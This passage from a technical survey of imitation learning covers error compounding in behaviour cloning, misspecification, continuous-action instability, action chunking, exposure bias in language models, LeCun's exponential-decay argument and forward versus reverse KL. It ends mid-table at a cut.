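$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The expected log loss per episode is therefore at least d, so a low total loss guarantees that few episodes contain any departure. Foster and colleagues proved that the policy with the lowest log loss on n demonstrations satisfies

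$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For infinite families, such as neural networks, other measures of complexity replace log |Π|.

If each step is worth up to one point, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If the only reward is one point for reaching the destination, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on T. Both results require log |Π| to stay fixed as T grows, which is why parameter sharing matters. If the family has a separate policy for each step, log |Π| is proportional to T and the bound for per-step rewards is quadratic again, which agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues.

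### When queries add nothing

Foster and colleagues also proved that queries cannot improve on the linear growth in general. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and two possible demonstrators, and each wrong action loses only one point. In this example, every algorithm, with or without queries, has a shortfall of at least a constant times T/n.

Suppose one drive in n takes place entirely in snow, which calls for different steering. A set of n recorded drives may include no snow, and the same is true of n practice drives with a human answering questions. The learner may then steer wrongly at every step of a snowy drive, losing T points with probability 1/n.

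Queries can still help with particular families of policies. If each step has its own policy, a version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with the recoverability u. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first move follows a complicated random pattern and the second move can repair any mistake in the first. Behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger only has to learn the repair, which takes far fewer episodes. In another example, one state reveals which policy the demonstrator is following, but the demonstrator never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits that state can learn the policy almost at once, but DAgger does not seek out such states. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived but still expect queries to help in practice.

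The robot experiments described earlier fit that expectation, since corrections worked better than extra demonstrations. Those experiments did not meet the theory's assumptions, because the robots' actions were continuous and nothing guaranteed that their networks could represent the human operators' behaviour.

### Demonstrators who act at random

People don't always do the same thing in the same situation. With a stochastic demonstrator, even a perfect copy often takes different actions, so d is no longer a useful measure. Foster and colleagues instead measure how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward:

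$$\sigma^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{P^{*}}\Big[\big(V^{*}_t(s_t)-Q^{*}_t(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here V*_t(s) is the demonstrator's average future reward from state s, and Q*_t(s, a) is that average if the demonstrator first takes action a. If the demonstrator is a writer, choosing at random between "big" and "large" adds nothing to σ² if readers like both equally, but sometimes making a serious mistake adds a lot.

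If the family contains the demonstrator's policy, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\log n\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If the demonstrator is deterministic, σ² is zero and only the second term remains. Otherwise, the first term dominates when n is large, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, not twice as many as for the second term.

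Since σ² can be as large as R², the shortfall with per-step rewards can, in the worst case, be of order T/√n. Keeping the shortfall below a fixed number of points then requires a number of demonstrations proportional to T², compared with T for a deterministic demonstrator. Querying the demonstrator does not change this in general. The number drops to order T if no single action can raise or lower the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount. If the total reward is bounded, the horizon again has no effect.

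### Testing longer horizons

Foster and colleagues trained imitators on episodes of 50 to 500 steps in several tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for moving to the right without falling. In the Atari game BeamRider, the player shoots enemies. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total stayed the same at every episode length. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that the shortfall will not grow with T.

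It did not grow appreciably in either task, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer episodes helped because they contain more examples. With n episodes of length T, the learner trains on nT state-action pairs.

In the text task, by contrast, the shortfall increased with T. A small transformer had to complete a string of round, square and curly brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. It earned one point for a valid string and nothing otherwise, so R was again fixed. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the task rather than to compounding, because longer strings need a more complicated policy and so a larger log |Π|. In support, they show that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator's weights also increased with T. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the weights is only an indirect measure of complexity. The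 same pattern appeared more weakly in a simple driving game.

These experiments also gave the imitators an unusual advantage. Each imitator had the same network architecture as its demonstrator, so a perfect copy was always possible. In Walker2d and BeamRider, the researchers also made the demonstrator deterministic.

### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

A language model trained on text from the internet probably cannot represent the exact distribution of that text, and a small model usually cannot copy a large one exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied how much this misspecification costs. They measured error by the square of the Hellinger distance introduced earlier, taken between the distributions of whole episodes. Multiplying out the square gives

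$$D_H^2(P,Q)=2-2\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

The squared distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. If the family contains the demonstrator's policy, the squared distance for the policy with the lowest log loss is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, whatever the horizon.

Suppose the best policy in the family is at squared distance ε² from the demonstrator (here ε is not the error rate). Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, log loss can select a policy whose squared distance is of order ε²T, up to a constant limit. For ε² = 0.001 and T = 500, ε²T is 0.5. On a score between 0 and 1, a policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most the square root of its squared distance. This bound is about 0.03 for the best policy and 0.71 for a policy at squared distance 0.5.

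An example shows why minimizing log loss can select such a poor model. Suppose a demonstrator answers requests with 500-token documents, and one request in 2,000 is for a document in French. The learner can choose between only two models.

- Model A writes English exactly as the demonstrator does, but gives each correct French token a tenth of the probability it should have.
- Model B writes French perfectly, but has a 0.1% chance at each English token of making a typing error that the demonstrator never makes.

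Model A is almost completely wrong on one document in 2,000, which gives it a squared distance of 0.001. Model B makes at least one error in 39% of its English documents, and its squared distance is 0.44. Most users would prefer model A.

Log loss favours model B. Each French document adds 500 × log 10, or about 1,151, to model A's loss, which raises its average over all documents by 0.58. The English errors raise model B's average loss by 0.50. More data would make the choice of model B more certain.

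The ρ-estimator, a technique from statistics, would choose model A instead. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, with enough data, it always finds a policy whose squared distance is within a constant factor of the best available. It compares policies by the probability they give to entire episodes and limits how much any one episode can count. In the example, this limit stops a few French documents from outweighing thousands of English ones. But the ρ-estimator has to search for the policy that does best in its worst comparison with any other policy, which is impractical for large models.

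Changing the loss function while still training one token at a time is less promising. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any such method can produce a policy whose squared distance from the demonstrator is of order T times that of the best available policy, even if the method has the demonstrator's exact probabilities. Their proof covers families with no parameter sharing, and the best policy in their example is at a squared distance of only 2^(−T). The proof therefore leaves open whether every such method must do this badly when misspecification is larger.

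Ordinary log loss can do even worse than a factor of T, because it imposes an enormous penalty on a model that gives near-zero probability to something the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator is a teacher, meaning a model that also supplies its probabilities, an engineer can mix those probabilities with the learner's when computing the loss. This brings the factor back to about T, ignoring logarithms.

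Rohatgi and colleagues studied simple models that compute next-token probabilities from a fixed set of features. They proved that, if a standard problem in cryptography is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than every power of T. This does not rule out a factor such as √T. For vocabularies of two tokens, they also give an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens together and reduces the factor to T/K, but the computation it needs grows rapidly with K.

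### Why continuous actions are harder

A steering angle is a real number, so a learner will almost never output exactly the angle the demonstrator chose. It then departs from the demonstrator in every episode, so d equals 1 and the bound Rd becomes useless. The learner's performance depends instead on whether small errors stay small.

An imitation learner's errors can compound even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* for smooth, deterministic demonstrators and systems that are stable both with and without the demonstrator's control. Their proof covers learners that also respond smoothly and use only the current state. These learners may be deterministic or add noise, as long as the noise has the same distribution in every state.

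Let ε_n be the error that a good algorithm achieves on the demonstrator's states with n demonstrations. For every algorithm that returns such simple policies, there is a problem on which its expected extra cost in use is at least of the order of

$$\min\big\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;c\big\}$$

where c depends on how smooth the learner is. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings, even if it also knows the cost function.

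A simplified example gives the idea of the proof. Let x be a car's distance from the middle of the lane and a the steering action. The learner does not know which of two systems it is in:

| System | Next position | Demonstrator's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5x + a | −x | −0.5x |
| 2 | 0.5x − a | x | −0.5x |

In both systems, the car's distance from the middle halves at each step, with or without the demonstrator's steering. But if the learner uses the action −x in system 2, the car moves from position x to 1.5x, so an initial error of one millimetre grows to almost a metre in 17 steps.

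If the demonstrator always stays exactly in the middle, the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system the car is in. In this example, the learner could avoid the danger by not steering. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed more elaborate systems in which doing nothing would contradict the demonstrations. No simple policy can match those demonstrations and remain stable in both systems. A learner that knew the true dynamics could reject the policies that make the system unstable.

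Behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over nearby states. In the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, a learner can also avoid it with a policy that is not smooth, uses earlier states, or has randomness that varies with the state. But they proved that if a system is unstable without the demonstrator's control, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case from demonstrations alone, even with these kinds of policy.

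These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues found no growth with T in Walker2d, although its actions are continuous.

Rounding each action to one of a finite set of values does not necessarily solve the problem, because the rounding errors can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that behaviour cloning with rounded actions and log loss avoids exponential growth if the system is stable and a small change in the state causes only a small change in the probabilities of the rounded actions. The effect of rounding then grows at most polynomially with T. Dividing the range of each action into equal bins suits the second condition better than some learned ways of grouping actions.

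### Action chunking and noise

Many robot policies use action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and the robot performs them all before the policy receives another. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

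In the steering example, suppose the car is in system 2 but the learner has the policy for system 1. From position x, it plans the actions −x, 0.5x, −0.25x and 0.125x, which would bring the car back to the middle in system 1. In system 2, these actions take the car to 1.5x, 0.25x, 0.375x and 0.0625x. A learner that replans after every step multiplies its error by 1.5 each time. If it instead carries out two actions before replanning, its error falls to a quarter with each two-action chunk. The plan is wrong, but its actions get smaller, and the system's own stability can reduce the error before the learner reacts to it.

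Zhang and colleagues proved a general version for systems that are stable without control. With sufficiently long chunks, the learner's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The chunk length needed grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. Their proof assumes that each chunk is what some policy would do in some stable system, which ordinary training does not enforce. The robot also has to carry out the chunk, so predicting eight actions and using only the first does not give this protection.

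For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues propose adding noise while collecting demonstrations. The demonstrator chooses an action, the machine carries it out with a small random disturbance, and the recording keeps the action the demonstrator intended. For example, a driver whose car is nudged slightly at random will spend some of the recording steering back to the middle. The nudges push the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the recordings show the largest corrections in those directions.

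If the demonstrator can stabilise the system, and both the demonstrator and the system respond smoothly, the learner's error when deployed is at most of order T times its error on a mixture of noisy and ordinary demonstrations. Unlike DAgger, learning from this mixture requires no queries to the demonstrator after training begins.

The table compares the worst-case results, where n is the number of demonstrations. Unless otherwise noted, the entries for discrete actions give the shortfall when each step earns at most one point.

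| Assumptions | Growth with T | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, no sharing across steps, queries allowed | T²/n | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Same, but known dynamics, deterministic demonstrator | Between T/n and T^1.5/n | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Exact copy possible, shared parameters, deterministic demonstrator | T/n | Foster and colleagues |
| Same, with a bounded total reward | None | Foster and colleagues |
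| Exact copy possible, shared parameters, stochastic demonstrator | T/√n | Foster and colleagues |
| No exact copy possible, log loss | Squared Hellinger distance at least of order T times the best available | Rohatgi and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, stable system, simple policy | Exponential | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, stable system, long enough chunks | None, relative to error on demonstrations | Zhang and colleagues |
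| Continuous actions, unstable system, ordinary demonstrations | Exponential | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, unstable system, noisy demonstrations added | T, relative to error on demonstrations | Zhang and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated robot that hangs up a tool. When they trained the policy on 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased its success rate. The policy received the full state of the simulation, so chunking cannot have helped by compensating for missing information. Researchers often give that explanation for chunking, along with the need to handle demonstrators who use several strategies.

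The same method failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without continual control. Many robot arms avoid this problem because the policy only chooses a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. That controller stabilizes the system that the policy commands.

Adding noise to the demonstrations improved performance on HalfCheetah about as much as more complicated methods that collect data in several rounds, but imitation failed badly when the researchers recorded the noisy actions instead of the intended ones. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics, which may not hold when a robot makes or breaks contact with an object, and Zhang and colleagues warn that random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

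## Exposure bias in text generation

Language models don't face the unstable dynamics that cause problems for robots, but a model's mistakes stay in the text from which it predicts every later token.

In ordinary training, a language model never has to continue from its own mistakes, because teacher forcing, a term that goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step. Take the training sentence "The ship left Savannah at dawn". After "The ship left", the model may give its highest probability to "Boston". That raises its loss, but the next step still starts from "The ship left Savannah". If the model picks "Boston" when writing for a user, it has to continue from "The ship left Boston".

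Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described this mismatch in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2016) named it exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and suggested that it makes errors accumulate. The mismatch is harmless for a perfect copy, which writes the same kind of text as its demonstrator. It harms an imperfect model only if the model imitates worse after its own text than after correct text.

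### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues proposed mixing the two kinds of context during training. For each prediction, the model receives the correct previous token with probability λ, and otherwise a token sampled from its own predictions. λ starts near 1 and falls during training, so the model gradually adapts to its own output. Their entry in the 2015 MSCOCO image-captioning challenge used this method and won.

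Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger, but no demonstrator looks at what the model wrote. The target is always the next token of the original text. If the model writes "old" after "The" in the sentence about the ship, the next target is still the third word of the original, "left", so the model learns to write "The old left".

Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this flaw remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Consider texts of two tokens. Log loss teaches the model the correct frequencies for the first token. For the second, the context is genuine with probability λ. Otherwise the context is a token the model sampled, which has no connection with the second token of that demonstration. The policy with the lowest loss averages over both cases:

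$$\pi(x_2\mid x_1)=\lambda\,P^{*}(x_2\mid x_1)+(1-\lambda)\,P^{*}(x_2)$$

Suppose half the demonstrations are "red square" and half are "blue circle". With λ = 0.5, the best policy follows "red" with "circle" a quarter of the time, although no demonstration contains "red circle". With λ = 0, it ignores the first word and picks a shape at random. Only λ = 1, which is teacher forcing, recovers the true distribution.

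The objection matters less when the input largely determines the correct output. A caption has to fit its picture whatever words the model has already chosen, which may be why the method did well at captioning. In open-ended writing, the right next word depends heavily on the previous ones.

### Measuring the excess error

To find out how much exposure bias costs, one can compare a model's imitation on two kinds of prefix. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* does this with a quantity called excess accumulated error. At each step, it takes the KL divergence between the demonstrator's next-token probabilities and the model's. The sum over the first l tokens, with prefixes that the model wrote, is

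$$E_{\text{own}}(l)=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

E_correct(l) is the same sum with prefixes from the demonstrator. The excess is the difference as a percentage:

$$\text{excess}(l)=100\%\times\frac{E_{\text{own}}(l)-E_{\text{correct}}(l)}{E_{\text{correct}}(l)}$$

If a model's divergence over 100 tokens totals 2.0 on correct prefixes and 3.0 on its own prefixes, the excess is 50%. A model with no exposure bias has an excess of zero. A model with a low excess can still imitate poorly. For example, a model with a divergence of 4.0 on correct prefixes and 4.4 on its own has an excess of only 10%, but it imitates worse than the first model on both.

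How the excess changes with length shows whether errors compound. If the excess levels off, total error on the model's own text grows at the same rate as error on correct text. If total error grows with the square of the length, the excess rises in proportion to length, and would reach 9,900% after 100 tokens in the worst case the εT² bound allows.

The measure requires the demonstrator's probabilities for text the demonstrator never wrote, which human authors cannot supply. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* therefore replaces the human authors with a version of GPT-2 that its researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They compared the smallest public GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, with this stand-in on 20,000 prompts. Each prompt was the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, which the model continued to a maximum length of 512 tokens.

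The results depended heavily on decoding, the rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends them all. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.

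| Decoding | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 texts | 70% | 0.81 |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The measured excess grew almost in proportion to length, so errors did compound, but slowly. Over 500 tokens, the worst case would be an excess of 49,900%, several hundred times the measured value.

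The high figures for greedy decoding and beam search also reflect both imperfect imitation and the way words are chosen. Even a perfect copy of a human writer would produce strange text if it always took the most probable word, because people don't write that way. Greedy decoding therefore leads even a well-trained model to prefixes that are rare in human text. A greedy continuation in the paper repeats one sentence about a broken blockade until the excerpt ends. Ordinary sampling is the fairer test of imitation, and its excess was 39%.

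The researchers conclude that lower exposure bias goes with better text, since the four sampling methods had both the smallest excess and the least repetition. The link is inconsistent, however, because beam search had a larger excess than greedy decoding but repeated itself less. Text generated with low excess can also still be false. For a prompt about the American Civil War, sampling at temperature 1.2 produced what they judged the most coherent continuation, but it describes General Grant's arrest at a fictitious "Battle of Camp Amish".

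Perplexity, the standard score for a language model, cannot detect exposure bias because it is computed on held-out text, where every prefix is correct. It is the exponential of the model's average log loss per token. In the GPT-2 experiment, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on correct prefixes, which is nearly automatic because one is a linear function of the other. Its correlation with the average error on the model's own prefixes was only 0.40.

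### Why earlier measurements disagreed

Three years earlier, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Neural Language Generation*. They found that language models often recover after a flawed prefix and estimated that removing the mismatch completely would improve performance by only about 3%.

The two studies measured different things. He and colleagues compared a model's behavior after a prefix from the data with its behavior after a prefix of the same length that the model had sampled. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* adds up the divergence over every step and includes greedy decoding and beam search. The choice of distance also matters, because KL divergence has no upper limit, while He and colleagues used distances that have one, such as total variation. For two options, total variation is the difference between the probabilities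 that the two distributions give to one of them.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two words with equal probability. The model gives one of them a probability of 0.01 after a correct prefix and 0.001 after a prefix it generated itself. The total variation distance rises by 2%, from 0.490 to 0.499, while the KL divergence rises by 71%, from 1.61 to 2.76. So the same change can look negligible or large, depending on the measure. The model would almost never write that word in either case, so the change in total variation distance is closer to what a reader of sampled text would notice. The change in KL divergence matters if the rare word is sometimes essential.

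### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns from a large teacher. This makes excess error easier to measure because the teacher can compute next-token probabilities for any prefix, including one the student generated.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the excess in students that answer questions about images. The teachers had seven to eight billion parameters, and most of the students had one to two billion. With either ordinary fine-tuning or standard distillation on correct prefixes, the excess rose quickly and then settled at around 30%. The students imitated their teachers less well on their own text, but the imitation didn't keep getting worse as the answers grew longer.

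Chen and colleagues reduced the excess with a small change to training. At each position in the correct text, they sampled four possible next tokens from the student and trained it to match the teacher's predictions after each one. The student therefore learned from prefixes that ended in one of its own tokens. Its excess then stayed between −10% and 10%, and was negative early in the answers. These negative values show that a student can match its teacher better on its own text than on correct text, although *Why Exposure Bias Matters* had treated the error on correct prefixes as the minimum.

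The change also raised the average score on six benchmarks from 64.3 to 66.4. The gain doesn't prove that exposure bias caused the earlier mistakes, because the students also received more supervision from the teacher at every position.

*DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) plotted the same measure against length for text-only models and again found exposure bias after standard distillation. Its method leaves the training text unchanged but trains the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers, converted into next-token probabilities, as well as its final output. This lowered the excess without training the student on text it had generated. For a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters, the average ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 17.6 to 21.1. The method probably improved the student on correct prefixes too, so the gain in ROUGE-L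 can't be attributed to reduced exposure bias alone.

The effect can be much larger in audio. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to remove noise from speech in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*. A tokenizer turns the noisy recording into a sequence of tokens, and the model generates a clean sequence one time step at a time, using the recording and its own earlier output. They then ran a speech recogniser on the result and on the original clean recording and counted how many words differed. The table gives these word error rates for three tokenizers. In the third column of figures, the model had trained without teacher forcing for its last five epochs (passes through the data). The last column is for a separate model of similar size that doesn't use earlier outputs.

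| Tokenizer | Correct earlier tokens | Own earlier tokens | Own, after five epochs without teacher forcing | Earlier tokens not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 30.2% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

With EnCodec, the error rate doubled when the model had to rely on its own output. Part of that gap arises because a model given the correct earlier tokens sees part of the clean recording, which a real system wouldn't have, so the gap isn't all due to exposure bias. The comparison with the last column avoids this problem. For all three tokenizers, a model trained only with teacher forcing did worse than one that ignored its earlier output, so access to that output hurt performance. Five epochs without teacher forcing removed most of this disadvantage, but only the EnCodec model then did better than the one that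 ignored its earlier output.

Della Libera and colleagues explain that the first two tokenizers were affected most because they represent each time step of audio with several tokens, four in this experiment, which the model predicts in parallel. If each token were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 19% of time steps would contain an error.

Training on the model's own output worked here despite Huszár's objection. Each clean token corresponds to one moment in the noisy recording, so the correct target hardly depends on the model's earlier output. The handwriting task in the DAgger experiments had the same property.

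Retrieval from long documents gives the opposite result. *S2LMR* (Hu and Ji, 2026) trained a model to find, one at a time, the passages needed to answer a question. To answer "Where was the apple before the bathroom?", the model has to find where someone dropped the apple, then when he went to the bathroom, then where he had been before that. Each choice depends on the passages it has already found. The paper compared training on correct earlier passages with training on passages the model had picked itself.

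At the document length used in training, the shares of questions for which the two versions found every passage differed by less than 0.04. On documents of about ten million tokens, the model trained on its own picks found every passage for 88% of questions, down from 99% on short documents. It missed the first passage 10% of the time, compared with less than 3% for a matched model trained on correct passages. Hu and Ji conclude that the exposure gap is small and that training on wrong picks does more harm, because the fixed target no longer fits what the model has found.

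Their evidence is indirect because they compared two ways of training instead of testing one model on both kinds of prefix. The task also had only three steps, so errors had little chance to compound. Still, the audio and retrieval results together suggest that practice on its own output helps a model if the training target is still correct after a mistake, and can hurt if it isn't.

### LeCun's exponential argument

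A much stronger claim about errors in long texts came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In 2023 he argued that language models which write one token at a time are "doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^{n}$$

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this gives a 37% chance. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the chance falls below 1 in 20,000. Like the car beside the ditch, the model has the same chance of a fatal mistake at every step and cannot recover from one.

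The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors at different tokens are independent, and that the model cannot recover from an error.

Error rates certainly differ between tokens. After "The capital of France is", the model has to know a fact, but after "Los Ange" it can hardly go wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build their reply on this difference. They divide a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and n − k others:

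$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Dividing tokens into key tokens and the rest doesn't by itself make a correct answer more likely. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.01%. The answer is still correct 37% of the time, because that chance depends on the sum of the error rates. The outlook for longer texts improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If the other tokens have no errors, the chance of a correct answer at 10,000 tokens depends on k as follows.

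| Growth of k, from 90 at 1,000 tokens | k at 10,000 tokens | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 6% |
| No further growth | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow slowly or stop growing, because even a long argument may rest on a limited number of decisions. Their evidence doesn't establish this. They cite other researchers' measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they describe this share as stable. But if the share is stable, k grows in proportion to length and the decay remains exponential. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on one benchmark, and that their predicted curves are not fitted to data.

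The argument does not require errors to be independent. If e is the chance of a first mistake at each token, given that everything before it was correct, the formula holds exactly for a constant e. Estimating e by counting all wrong tokens, however, can give too high a value. If 1,000-token answers contain one wrong token on average and errors are independent, 37% of answers have no errors. If errors cluster so that each faulty answer has 20 of them, 95% of answers have none. Compounding produces such clusters because one mistake makes others more likely. This makes faulty answers worse, but it also means that the average error rate overstates how many answers are faulty.

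Arbuzov and colleagues also point to self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. The gain shows that separate attempts often go wrong in different ways, but the formula concerns errors within one attempt, and the gain doesn't show whether those are independent.

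The assumption that a model cannot recover is the least realistic. A model can notice a slip in its working and correct it a few lines later. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of taking a correct line of reasoning off course, and each token after that has a 5% chance of bringing it back. In a long text, the reasoning is then on course

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.001}\approx 98\%$$

of the time, and this share doesn't fall with length. Even a small chance of recovery therefore changes the result completely, provided it is well above the chance of a new mistake. Whether a correction counts depends on the task. It can rescue the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a false sentence in a biography stays false unless someone removes it. Models also sometimes build on their earlier false statements instead of correcting them.

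LeCun's argument still shows that long answers require very low error rates. If a task allows mistakes that nobody can repair, and these occur at a constant rate, the probability of success does decay exponentially with length. To get 90% of answers right, a model can make at most about one such mistake per 9,500 tokens if answers are 1,000 tokens long, and one per 950,000 if they are 100,000 tokens long. The formula would apply equally to a person or to a program that doesn't write one token at a time, and it doesn't rule out lowering the error rate e through better training.

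Measurements on long tasks suggest that the rate of fatal mistakes has fallen greatly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which still leaves Claude Opus 4.5 at more than four hours. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the longest its tasks can reliably measure.

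These results count against the idea that exponential decay sets a low and permanent ceiling, but they don't refute the decay itself for any one model, since models still fail more often on longer tasks. If LeCun's formula applied to minutes of work instead of tokens, going from 3.5 to 320 minutes would mean that the rate of fatal mistakes fell by a factor of about 90.

METR's figures also cannot show how far the recent systems would have got by imitation alone, because developers trained them by reinforcement learning as well. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice in continuing from its own mistakes, which teacher forcing does not.

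## Forward KL and demonstrators who differ from one another

Errors need at least two steps to compound, because an early mistake has to change what happens later. Imitation can also go wrong in a single step if the demonstrators disagree about what to do at that step. This problem is caused by the loss function and the kinds of policy the learner can represent, so more demonstrations of the same kind may not fix it.

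### What forward and reverse KL penalise

Behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL. In a single state, the two divergences are

$$\text{forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \pi^{*}(a)\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^{*}(a)}$$

with an integral in place of the sum if actions are continuous.

The forward KL weights each action's log ratio, log(π*(a)/π(a)), by how often the demonstrators take that action. If they sometimes take an action and the learner gives it almost no probability, the log ratio is very large, and at probability zero the divergence is infinite. An action that nobody demonstrated has a weight of zero, so it raises the divergence only by taking probability away from demonstrated actions. If the learner puts a share η of its probability on undemonstrated actions and divides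 the rest exactly as the demonstrators do, then π(a) = (1 − η)π*(a) for every demonstrated action. The forward KL is then −log(1 − η), which is close to η when η is small. For example, putting 1% of the probability on undemonstrated actions gives a divergence of about 0.01.

The reverse KL weights each action by the learner's own probability. It is infinite if the learner gives any probability to an action that no demonstrator took, but leaving out an action they did take adds little. If the learner reproduces only a share k of the demonstrators' behaviour, in the right proportions, the reverse KL is −log k, which is 0.69 when the learner leaves out half.

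*f-GAIL* (2020) uses this difference in weighting to explain why forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking. A mode is a peak in the demonstrators' distribution, such as one of two common routes, and reverse KL favours a policy that reproduces one mode well.

### Passing an obstacle

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* illustrates the difference with racing drivers who steer round an obstacle, some to the left and some to the right. As a numerical example, let a be the car's sideways position when it reaches an obstacle that spans −0.5 to 0.5. Half the demonstrators aim for −1 and half for +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The nearest edge of the obstacle is five standard deviations from where they aim, so they crash about three times in ten million.

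Squared-error regression trains a network to output the single action c that minimizes the average (a − c)² over the demonstrated actions a. That c is their mean, which is 0, so the car drives into the obstacle every time.

A Gaussian policy with mean m and variance v can also adjust its spread. Its expected log loss is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a-m)^2\big]}{2v}=\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)+\frac{1.01+m^2}{2v}$$

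which is lowest at m = 0 and v = 1.01. The variance is 1 from the distance between the two groups and the centre, plus 0.01 from the spread within each group. This policy gives 38% of its probability to the obstacle. If v is fixed in advance, only m² matters, so the maximum-likelihood mean is again 0. Squared-error regression is therefore maximum likelihood for a Gaussian of fixed width.

| Learner's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Crashes |
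|---|---|---|---|
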